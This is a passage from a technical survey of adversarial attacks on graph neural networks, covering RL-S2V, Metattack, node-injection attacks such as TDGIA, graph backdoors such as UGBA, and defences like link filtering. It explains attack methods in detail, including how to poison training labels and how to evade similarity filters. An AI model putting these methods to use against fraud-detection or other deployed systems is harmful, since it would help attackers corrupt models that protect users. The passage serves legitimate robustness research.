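That 10% was the most useful part of the graph, however. It consisted of the nodes closest to the target, 281 papers in Cora-ML, which probably include nearly everything that affects the target's prediction in a two-layer GCN. The experiment shows that an attacker does not need to know distant parts of the graph. It did not test attackers in a much worse position, such as an outsider who knows a random tenth of a bank's transactions, or one who knows the target's own links but not those of its contacts.

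### RL-S2V: learning from predictions alone

Dai and colleagues designed an attack to work without the victim model's parameters or gradients. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. Each action adds or deletes one link. After the last permitted change, the program receives +1 if the victim's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is still right.

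The program learns a function Q*, which estimates the final reward from taking action a in state s, where the state is the partly altered graph together with the target:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The value of a change, Q*, is its immediate reward r, which is zero until the last step, plus the value of the best change that could follow it. Once the program has learned Q*, it picks the change with the highest value.

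A graph with N nodes has about N²/2 possible links, which is too many to score individually on a large graph. RL-S2V therefore picks one end of the link and then the other, which takes about 2N scores. It computes the scores with a GNN called structure2vec (S2V). Because one Q* covers all targets, RL-S2V can also attack targets on which it has never queried the victim.

The first test was on graph classification, where the model assigns a class to a whole graph. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs made of one, two or three disconnected pieces and trained structure2vec models to count the pieces. The attacker could change one link but not the number of pieces, so any new error was the model's mistake. This is much harder to establish when a model predicts a paper's topic. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models that combine neighbours' data two or five times.

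| Nodes per graph | Rounds of combining | No attack | Random change | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 42.9 |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 91.3 |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.6 | 73.6 | 61.0 |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9 | 85.7 | 49.5 |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 66.1 |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 64.7 |

With five rounds, RL-S2V lowered the model's accuracy by 8 points on the smallest graphs, 48 on the middle ones and 34 on the largest. Even in this artificial task, results at one graph size did not reliably predict results at another.

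The 2018 comparison with random changes was not entirely fair, because the random attack had only one try per graph, while RL-S2V had learned from a large number of queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) repeated the experiment on the smallest graphs and got a similar final result for RL-S2V, but random changes were a very strong attack when allowed up to 400 tries per graph.

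### One deleted link

For node classification, Dai and colleagues gave the attacker a much smaller budget than Nettack's. After training, the attacker could delete one link within two steps of the target and could not add any. They tested this attack on 1,000 test nodes in each of three citation graphs and on a financial graph with over two million nodes. They then tried every permitted deletion for every node to find the most damage any attacker could do. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent.

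| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Gradient, with full access to the model | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| RL-S2V, from predicted classes only | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Best possible deletion | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 |

The last row gives an exact result, which is unusual in this literature. No attacker with the same budget could do better against the same model. On Cora, a single deletion can flip about one in eight of the GCN's correct predictions (10.3 of 81.0 points of accuracy), and no single deletion can flip the rest.

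RL-S2V and the gradient attack both found nearly all of the vulnerable nodes on Cora and Citeseer. The search was easy because there were so few links near each target, so this result doesn't show that RL-S2V would do as well on a harder search. On 500 further nodes per graph, where it could not query the model, RL-S2V did about half to two-thirds of the greatest possible damage.

With a single link, Nettack flipped more than twice the share of predictions on Cora that the best possible deletion did. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ngo and colleagues used different targets and more training labels, but the gap fits Wu and colleagues' finding that attacks tend to add links rather than remove them. An attacker who adds a link can connect the target to any paper in the graph, instead of only removing support it already has.

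Dai and colleagues deliberately kept to one deletion because they worried that removing two links from a node with only a few might change its correct label. Two deletions would have brought accuracy down to 60% or lower. By contrast, Nettack's rule allows five changes to a node with three links.

Neither study estimated how often a real attacker would succeed. RL-S2V is closer to an outsider's attack because it doesn't need the model's parameters, but it still has access to the graph and can test an unlimited number of altered versions. On a live network, a fraudster would usually have to make or break a real link to see how the model responds, and *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* points out that many queries cost money and raise the risk of detection. The 2018 experiments did not penalise failed attempts or monitor for them.

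## Experiments that lower accuracy across a whole graph

Nettack and RL-S2V pick separate changes for every target, whereas a global attacker needs one set of changes that causes errors across the whole graph. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann published the first poisoning attack of this kind on GNNs, which later papers call Metattack. By changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML, it raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. This increase is substantial, but far smaller than Nettack's effect on single nodes.

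### How Metattack chooses a link

A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that someone fixes before training. Researchers sometimes tune hyperparameters by differentiating through the whole training run to find how a small change in one would alter the trained model's loss. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter and searches for changes that make the trained model worse.

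It uses Nettack's surrogate and trains it from random weights for T = 100 steps. Leaving out a momentum term, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta_t}(A)\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights and α is the learning rate. A appears in every step, so the final weights θ_T depend on it, and the gradient of the attacker's loss has two parts:

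$$\nabla_A L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of a link on the predictions of a model whose weights stay fixed, and an evasion attacker needs only this term. The second is the effect of the link on the weights. To compute it, the attacker must work back through all 100 training steps and keep every intermediate set of weights in memory.

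Since a link cannot change by a tiny amount, Metattack uses this gradient only to rank pairs of nodes. The score of a pair is

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2a_{uv})\,\left[\nabla_A L_{\text{attack}}\right]_{uv}$$

For an unlinked pair, a_uv is 0 and the score equals the gradient. For a linked pair, the score is the negative of the gradient, because the only possible change is a deletion. Metattack flips the pair with the highest score, provided the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links. It then trains a new surrogate on the altered graph and repeats until the budget runs out. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows 399 changes and so takes about 40,000 training steps, but these run quickly. *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack with the same percentage budget on Citeseer took 129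 seconds.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the second term, the effect of links on the surrogate's weights. When Li and colleagues changed 10% of the links in Cora, the full attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 71.6%. A version that retrained the surrogate but ignored this term lowered it only to 81.7%.

### Guessing the missing labels

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but cannot calculate the loss there without knowing the correct labels. One option is to raise the loss on the labelled nodes, in the hope that a model that fits its training data badly will also generalise badly. But a model can fit its training data well and still generalise badly, so an attacker who relies on this loss can miss some of the most useful changes.

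Zügner and Günnemann's main version instead trains a model on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as correct, and looks for links that will make the retrained model's predictions differ from them. The victim model still trains only on the genuine labels. At a 5% budget, this version produced an error rate of 24.5% on Cora-ML, against 22.0% for the version that used the training loss.

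The guessed labels seem to be good enough. Giving the attack the true labels did not help on Cora-ML or Citeseer, though it raised the error rate on PolBlogs from 22.5% to 25.6%. At a 10% budget, however, the version that used the training loss did more harm on Cora-ML and PolBlogs than the version that guessed labels.

### Results at three budgets

Zügner and Günnemann trained the victim ten times on each poisoned graph. The table shows a GCN's error rate in per cent on the unlabelled nodes. The Metattack results are for the version with guessed labels. DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", is a much simpler attack that deletes random links within classes and adds random links between them.

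| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE, 5% of links | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Metattack, 1% | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| Metattack, 5% | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack, 10% | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

Changing 1% of the edges has an effect within the margin of error on the two citation graphs. In Cora-ML, that means forging or deleting 80 well-chosen citations.

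On Citeseer, an attack with a 5% budget made the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 6.1 points, so the links cannot have added more than that on the clean graph. Where links contribute more, an attacker would have to lower accuracy further to make the GCN worse than a model that ignores them.

The changes also lowered the accuracy of models unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk's error rate on PolBlogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two classes.

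PubMed was too large for the full attack, so Zügner and Günnemann used an approximation that adds up gradients along the training run without differentiating through it. With 5% of edges changed, it raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%. The same kind of approximation had added 5.2 points on Cora-ML and almost nothing on Citeseer. The PubMed result is therefore weak evidence on whether larger graphs are safer, because the approximation is weaker than the full attack and its effect varied so much between small graphs.

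### Swapping the weights

To find out how the poisoning worked, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML and trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one. Then they ran each trained GCN on the other graph.

The clean weights were 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The poisoned weights were only 52% accurate on the clean graph and even less accurate on the poisoned one. Altering about 2,000 links therefore lowered the accuracy of a model trained on the clean graph by two points, while training on the altered links lowered accuracy by 33 points even when the model was tested on the clean graph.

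The attack makes the model learn the wrong weights but leaves most of the information needed to classify the test nodes intact. Repairing the graph after training therefore doesn't help unless the defender also retrains the model. For the same reason, these changes would make a very poor evasion attack.

### Mostly new links between classes

The table shows how Metattack divided its changes on Cora-ML, in per cent.

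| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Links deleted | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Links added | 9.4 | 71.4 |

About four in five changes add links, mostly between nodes of different classes. The attacks by Mujkanovic and colleagues also mostly added links, whichever model or defence they targeted.

One possible reason is that a sparse graph has far more missing links than existing ones. Li and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of two 150-node classes, with every node linked to all the others in its class and to none outside it. This graph has about as many links to delete as to add, yet insertions made up 72% of Metattack's changes at a 5% budget and 93% at a 10% budget.

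A better explanation is that deleting a link only removes support for the right class, while inserting one adds evidence for a wrong class. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified graph in which every node has the same degree. Their proof holds only for fairly small budgets. With a degree of four and 10% of nodes labelled, the limit is about 3.8% of the links, below the usual budget of 5%.

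The type of link changed cannot fully explain the damage Metattack does. DICE makes only the two kinds of change that Metattack favours, and it uses the true label of every node, but it did much less harm. Waniek and colleagues introduced DICE in 2018 to hide people and communities in social networks, and attack papers use it as a baseline. Zügner and Günnemann also compared Metattack's new links with ordinary ones by the distance between their ends, their position in the network and the degrees of their nodes. They found only a slight tendency to link distant, low-degree nodes and did not explain why the changes did so much damage.

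### Projected gradient descent on edges

Metattack never takes back a change, even if a later one makes it pointless. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this by adjusting all the possible changes together. They gave every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 means leaving the pair alone and 1 means flipping it. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs. The attack repeats the step

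$$s \leftarrow \Pi\left[\,s + \eta\,\nabla_s L_{\text{attack}}(s)\,\right]$$

where η is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the numbers back within the budget. It subtracts the same amount from every entry, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For instance, suppose that the budget is two changes and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. These add up to 2.3, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each.

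After 200 steps the numbers are still fractions, but a citation link must be either present or absent. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each number as the probability of flipping that pair, drew 20 random sets of changes, and kept the most harmful one that stayed within the budget. This conversion can weaken the attack, because the loss for a graph with fractional links may differ from the loss for any real graph near it.

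The first version of this attack leaves the model's weights fixed. With 5% of the links changed, it raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy attack on the same fixed model reached 25.2% and 34.6%, and Metattack only 22.7% and 31.2%, as expected from the weight-swapping result.

For poisoning, Xu and colleagues alternated between updating the changes to the graph and retraining the weights. This did about as much harm as Metattack. The error rate was 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer under their attack, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% under Metattack. They warned that the comparison was not quite fair, because their retraining could have produced poor weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the alternating method as weaker than computing an ordinary evasion attack and retraining on the result. They had more success applying projected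 gradient descent to Metattack's gradients.

### The changes cluster around labelled nodes

Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack makes most of its changes next to the nodes whose labels the model trains on, a pattern that Zügner and Günnemann had missed in their comparison. Li and colleagues counted the changes on Cora with 10% of nodes labelled. Of 253 changes, 238 were between a labelled and an unlabelled node, 13 between two labelled nodes, and two between unlabelled nodes. If the attack had picked pairs at random, only about 48 changes would have involved a labelled node.

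Cora's largest component has about 248 labelled nodes at this setting, so a budget of "5% of the edges" came to roughly one changed link per labelled node, when the average node has four links. The model therefore learned from heavily altered examples, while most of the nodes it had to classify kept their original neighbours.

Li and colleagues then made the changed links between labelled and unlabelled nodes one-way. The attack did more harm than the original when only the labelled nodes received information through these links, and much less when only the unlabelled nodes did. This fits the result of the weight swap very well, and I trust the two experiments together more than either alone.

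It also suggests why DICE is weak. DICE spreads its changes across the whole graph, so the labelled and unlabelled nodes acquire similar bad links and the model can partly learn to compensate for them. Zhan and Pei restricted DICE to changes in or next to the training set. This made little difference at small budgets, but at a budget of 50% of the links it produced an error rate 56% higher than ordinary DICE.

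The clustering makes a simple defence possible. Zhan and Pei trained the GCN on the validation nodes, a second labelled set that developers normally keep for choosing settings. With 20% of Cora's links changed, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 80.5%. An attacker who expected this could poison both sets, so it is not a lasting defence, but it shows how much Metattack relies on knowing which labels the model will train on.

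Limited knowledge of the graph weakens the attack too. Zügner and Günnemann gave Metattack only the labelled nodes and enough nearby nodes to make up 30% of the graph. With 10% of the links changed, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML was 21.2%, compared with 34.5% under full knowledge. On Citeseer it was 28.7%, almost the same as with no attack.

### Does the attack need a small training set?

If the damage comes from corrupting a few labelled examples, more labels should help. Suppose that every node has k links, a share t of the nodes has labels, and the attacker adds links equal to a share Δ of the total, all between labelled nodes of different classes. Each labelled node then gains

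$$\frac{\Delta k}{t}$$

wrong neighbours on average. With k = 4 and Δ = 5%, that is two wrong neighbours when 10% of nodes have labels, but only 0.4 when half of them do.

Li and colleagues varied the share of labelled nodes while using Metattack to change 10% of the links. Each cell shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

| Nodes labelled | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
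| 10% | 83.6 → 71.6 | 74.6 → 67.5 | 95.0 → 70.4 |
| 30% | 87.0 → 81.3 | 76.3 → 75.8 | 95.2 → 73.6 |
| 50% | 87.2 → 83.1 | 77.7 → 75.7 | 95.4 → 74.0 |
| 90% | 93.7 → 79.4 | 82.3 → 76.5 | 98.3 → 76.1 |

On the citation graphs, labelling 50% of the nodes instead of 10% removed about two-thirds of the damage. The damage returned at 90% because Metattack had switched to attacking the unlabelled nodes, which were now the smaller group. Cora had only about 250 unlabelled nodes at that point, and the budget allowed two changes for each. Projected gradient descent on the training loss kept attacking the labelled nodes and did almost no damage once half the nodes had labels.

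On PolBlogs, however, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by more than 20 points at every split, possibly because the dataset has no word features for the model to use alongside the links. So a small training set makes poisoning easier on some graphs, but a large one does not guarantee protection.

This matters for large graphs because their owners often have labels for only a tiny share of the nodes. If an attack needs about one change per labelled node, and investigators have labelled 10,000 of a network's ten million accounts, then 10,000 changes, a tiny share of the network's links, might be enough to poison the model. None of these experiments tested this, and the attacker would have to know which accounts had labels. But the possibility means that the large number of links a 5% budget requires is not good evidence that large graphs are safe.

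### The same attack with very different results

Published accuracy figures for Metattack vary so much that a single figure means little without its set-up. With 20% of Cora's links changed and 10% of nodes labelled, Zhan and Pei measured a GCN accuracy of 55.9% and Li and colleagues 60.3%. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, measured 74.6%, a loss of only about six points. Li's and Ma's groups used the same software library for the attack. Ma's group kept the whole of Cora instead of its largest component, and Zhan and Pei dropped the degree test, but neither difference obviously explains a gap of this size.

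Ma and colleagues also ran the attack on a 12,011-node sample of ogbn-products, where the GCN's accuracy fell by only 3.3% in relative terms. When they replaced the word counts in Cora with text representations from a language model, accuracy under attack rose to 80.6% for the best GCN. Part of that gain came from higher accuracy before the attack, but the relative loss also fell, from 7.9% to 4.5%.

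### Why single nodes fall so much more easily

Nettack left only 1% of predictions correct on Cora-ML, while Metattack with a 5% budget left about 75% correct. Most of this difference comes from the attacks' budgets. Metattack's 399 changes caused about 200 additional errors among some 2,500 unlabelled papers, or one error for every two changes. Nettack needed about three changes to flip the surrogate's prediction for one paper, so Metattack was at least as efficient per change. Metattack could also target the papers that were easiest to flip, whereas Nettack's targets were chosen for it.

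Nettack allowed far more changes per target. The same allowance for every unlabelled paper in Cora-ML would total over 19,000 changes, more than twice the number of links in the graph.

Ma and colleagues' results also show that attacking a single node is much easier than lowering accuracy across the whole graph, even when that node is better connected. Five changes aimed at a single Cora paper with more than ten links cut a GCN's accuracy on such targets by 32% in relative terms, while changing a fifth of all the links cut accuracy over the whole test set by 8%.

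## Experiments that add nodes or plant triggers

On a citation graph, Nettack and Metattack add and delete links between existing papers. Few attackers could do this in practice, because a paper's reference list rarely changes after publication, but anyone can write a new paper and cite whatever they like. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use this example in *TDGIA* to argue for studying node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes with their own links but does not change existing nodes' features or the links between them. On a social or payment network, an attacker would do this by opening accounts.

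A new node's influence depends on how the defender builds the graph. A fake paper affects the papers it cites only because researchers treat citations as undirected. If information passed only from cited papers to the papers citing them, fake papers could not influence existing ones. Where a link needs consent, the attacker also has to get the target to accept the link, as with a friend request.

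### Choosing links and features for the new nodes

Injection enlarges the adjacency matrix A and the feature matrix X:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & V \\ V^{\top} & A_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker chooses the links between old and new nodes (V), the links among the new nodes (A_new) and the new nodes' features (X_new) to minimise the number of target nodes that the model classifies correctly. The budget limits the number of new nodes, the number of links per new node and the range of the features.

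This search is much smaller than the search for the best rewiring. Adding 500 nodes to a graph of 660,000 creates about 330 million possible links between new and old nodes, while the existing nodes form about 218 billion pairs. If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can also use the gradient to find harmful values without rounding them.

### TDGIA and the KDD Cup graph

In 2020, the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, tested node injection on a citation graph with about 2.9 million links and 659,574 nodes, 33 times as many nodes as PubMed. Contestants could add up to 500 nodes with at most 100 links each, and they tried to make already trained models misclassify 50,000 test papers. They didn't know the victim models or the test papers' labels, but they had the whole graph, all the features and the labels of other papers. An outsider could get all this only if the graph were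 public.

TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues published after the contest, gives each target v a score based on its degree d_v:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}$$

Here d is the link limit for a new node, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The two terms reflect the weight that a new neighbour gets in a GCN and in a model that takes plain averages, so targets with few links score highest. TDGIA also favours targets that its surrogate still classifies correctly. It adds nodes in batches, links them to high-scoring targets, and then uses gradients to adjust the new nodes' features. Choosing links this way did almost twice as much damage as simpler methods.

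The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over several defended models with more weight on the most robust. AFGSM, an earlier injection method, was the strongest rival attack on all three graphs.

| Graph | Nodes | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup | 659,574 | 68.6 | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 71.3 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 88.1 |

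The best contest entry lowered accuracy on the KDD Cup graph by 3.7 points, and TDGIA lowered it by 8.1. The comparison favours TDGIA because Zou and colleagues could study the contest's defences first. Most of those defences discarded nodes with close to 100 links, so TDGIA gave each node it added at most 88.

The budget was still modest, at most 44,000 new links, which is 1.5% of the graph's total and less than one per target. The unweighted mean accuracy of the twelve defended models fell from 65.5% to 55.0%, or about ten extra errors for each fake paper. So a global attack can substantially reduce accuracy on a graph of this size, even for models built to resist it. Undefended models fared much worse, with most of the top attacks cutting a plain GCN's accuracy from 68% to below 35%.

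The attacker's control over features is the least realistic part. TDGIA can set each of a fake paper's 100 features to any value between −1 and 1, while a forger would have to write a text that produced those values. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) addresses this problem by using language models to attack at the level of text. It also gives the attacker far fewer labels, all from a small subset of the test nodes.

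### Why similarity filters catch injected nodes

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proved that the best injection attack on a fixed linear GNN does at least as much damage as the best rewiring attack with the same budget. Where a rewiring attacker would link target node u to node v, an injection attacker can add a node w, link it to both, and choose its features so that the prediction for u changes by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust w's features to do more harm.

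However, the theorem measures one budget in new nodes and the other in changed links or features. One new node can have dozens of links, so equal budgets can involve very different amounts of tampering.

Adjusting w's features also tends to make it less like its target. Chen and colleagues measure this with a version of homophily based on features instead of classes:

$$h_u = \cos\left(X_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right)$$

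This is the similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Injection lowers it more than rewiring does, so a defender can remove many harmful links by deleting those between dissimilar nodes. According to a second theorem, injection does no more damage than rewiring after this defence. The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it assumes that the features directly encode each node's class, and its proof skips one case as "unlikely to happen" without ruling it out.

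Chen and colleagues then made the attacker preserve homophily by rewarding a high average h_u among the new nodes as well as errors on the targets. The attack lost some of its effect on undefended models but became far more harmful to models that filter links. The table shows the accuracy of the best filtering model in per cent. The attacks on Aminer and Reddit targeted 800 chosen nodes, and the others targeted the whole test set.

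| Graph | Most links added | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA preserving homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,200 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 |
| Computers (Amazon products) | 45,000 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 150,000 | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Aminer | 7,500 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 25.8 |
| Reddit | 30,000 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 78.2 |

Filtering nearly stopped the ordinary attack on Cora and Reddit, but not on Aminer, which has the same number of nodes and links as the KDD Cup graph. When the attacker preserved homophily, filtering failed on all five graphs. Models that combined several defences resisted this attack better. The best lost about eight points on Cora, ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, but 37 on Aminer.

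These budgets are larger than they seem. The 60 papers added to Cora are 2% of its nodes, but their links amount to 23% of its edges, nearly five times the usual 5% budget. On Aminer, the new links are 0.26% of the total, but that is nine per target, more than the average node had originally.

Instead of inventing a hundred precise feature values, an attacker may be able to copy a real profile, which is much easier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attack was limited to attaching real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged. No attacked graph had lower homophily than the training graphs, so a filter for abnormally low homophily would have caught none of them.

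*PEANUT* (2026) needs no surrogate model, but it needs the victim model's internal representation of each node, which few deployed systems would reveal. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) always links the new node directly to its target, so it suits networks where anyone can follow anyone. An organised group of fraudsters could plausibly open many accounts at once.

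### Backdoors in models that classify whole graphs

Before training, a backdoor attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes and links, called a trigger, to some training examples and labels them with a chosen class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attacker wants the model to predict the chosen class whenever the trigger appears but behave normally on clean data, so that its owner notices nothing.

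Two groups published the first such attacks on GNNs in 2020. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied models that classify whole graphs. Each graph showed the immediate contacts of one Bitcoin transaction, Twitter user or researcher, and the average graph had between 12 and 73 nodes, depending on the dataset. They poisoned 5% of the training graphs with a dense random trigger about a fifth the size of an average graph. The table shows the share of test graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

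| Where the trigger appeared | Bitcoin | Twitter | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two or three points. A large trigger can cause errors just by disrupting the graph, so the third row shows its effect on a model with no backdoor. The trigger still produced the attacker's class more than half the time, which means the poisoning accounts for only part of the 0.75.

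This attack requires a lot of control. On Twitter, where the networks average 63 accounts, the attacker has to replace all the links among 13 randomly chosen accounts. An ordinary outsider could not do that, though someone whose contacts are mostly accomplices could. According to *BadImplant* (2026), almost all later backdoors for graph classification also replaced part of the graph, so *BadImplant* adds its trigger to the graph instead.

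Zhang, Jia and colleagues also tested a defence that classifies many random samples of a graph's node pairs and takes a majority vote. On the Twitter dataset, it cut the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points when the trigger was 20% of the average graph's size, but by less than one point when it was 30%.

In *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead publishes a pre-trained model that already contains the backdoor. The attack, GTA, generates a separate trigger for each graph. With 1% of the victim's data, it succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on a model pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. Against single nodes, it succeeded 90% of the time on a Bitcoin graph of 5,664 nodes and 69% of the time on a Facebook graph of 12,539. The threat is realistic for anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, but a bank that trains its own model doesn't face it.

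### UGBA: 160 poisoned nodes among 169,343

In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested backdoor attacks on larger graphs. They first showed that older attacks needed many poisoned nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, GTA succeeded 37% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes and 95% with 2,400. Even then, deleting the 10% of links between the least similar nodes cut its success rate to 1.4%.

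Their own attack, UGBA, poisons nodes that are typical of many others, so that the model learns as much as possible from each one. Each trigger is three new nodes that resemble the node they attach to, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues made injected nodes preserve homophily. The table gives percentages averaged over three types of GNN. "Filtered" means the defender deleted links between dissimilar nodes.

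| Graph | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | GTA success, filtered | UGBA success | UGBA success, filtered | Clean accuracy without → with UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 17.6 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 83.1 → 83.9 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 40 | 28.1 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 80 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 90.3 | 46.4 → 46.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 160 | 0.0 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 65.5 → 64.1 |

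In an inductive setting, UGBA worked about as well on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora, although ogbn-arxiv has about 60 times as many nodes. It poisoned 160 nodes in ogbn-arxiv, which is less than 0.1% of the total but equal to about 1% of the number of labelled nodes.

Part of UGBA's success may come from the three new neighbours rather than the poisoning. Dai, Lin and colleagues ran TDGIA, which doesn't alter the training data, on ogbn-arxiv against a GCN that filtered links. TDGIA succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 94% for UGBA. If the two rates measure the same thing, the backdoor adds about 28 percentage points.

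The attacker's power over labels is the hardest assumption to accept. Dai, Lin and colleagues point out that social networks often collect labels from user reports, so an attacker could file false reports. This seems plausible for spam, but much less so for fraud cases that trained investigators label. Clean-label backdoors, such as the one in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), are meant to work without false labels. UGBA's attacker also has the victim's training data, whereas *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) allows access to only a small part of it.

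### Stronger triggers and the first defences

Later attacks need even less poison. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) compares several methods on three graphs that contain more than one type of node. At a poisoning budget of 1%, UGBA succeeded 85% of the time. DPGBA, which is designed to keep its triggers' features statistically normal, succeeded 96% of the time. Two versions of SBA, the random-trigger attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, succeeded only 31% and 35% of the time. At a budget of 10%, all of these methods succeeded more than 93% of the time.

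*FedLSG* (2026) tested attacks on federated learning, in which several data owners train a model together. It reports that SBA never succeeded on Flickr or ogbn-arxiv, even at greater strength, while UGBA and DPGBA remained very effective. *FedLSG* attributes SBA's failure to graph size, arguing that a large graph dilutes the influence of a few poisoned nodes. But a GNN's prediction for a node draws only on its neighbourhood, and Dai, Lin and colleagues got SBA to work 76% to 86% of the time on ogbn-arxiv by poisoning 2,400 nodes. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples therefore seems a better explanation than graph size.

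Some defences look for traces that triggers leave in the features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) argues that any effective backdoor lowers the average similarity between poisoned nodes and their neighbours, while *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) looks for too much similarity. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) instead deletes links at random and flags nodes whose predictions vary unusually widely, since a poisoned node's prediction depends heavily on the link to its trigger. Against DPGBA on Cora and PubMed, more than 85% of the flagged nodes were poisoned, and the attack's success fell to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. However, both graphs are small, and DPGBA was not designed to evade this defence.

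## Defences, and how they fared when attackers adapted to them

The similarity filter that nearly stopped TDGIA on Cora failed once Chen and colleagues designed an attack around it. Defences against changed links fared similarly. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 of them and found that researchers had tested virtually all of them only with attacks that took no account of the defence. When the team designed custom attacks against seven of the most popular defences, most of the seven did little or no better than an undefended GCN.

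Three of the seven defences clean the graph before or during training (Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN). Another three change how the model combines information from a node's neighbours (RGCN, GNNGuard and Soft Median), and GRAND changes how the model is trained.

### Cleaning the graph

Jaccard-GCN is the defence that Wu and colleagues based on shared words. If W_u is the set of words in paper u, the similarity of two linked papers is

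$$J(u,v) = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

The defence scores each link by the Jaccard similarity of the two papers it joins, so two papers with 20 words each and four in common score 4/36, or 0.11. It deletes every link that scores zero, or below some small threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains. This works well against Nettack and Metattack, which often link papers that have no words in common.

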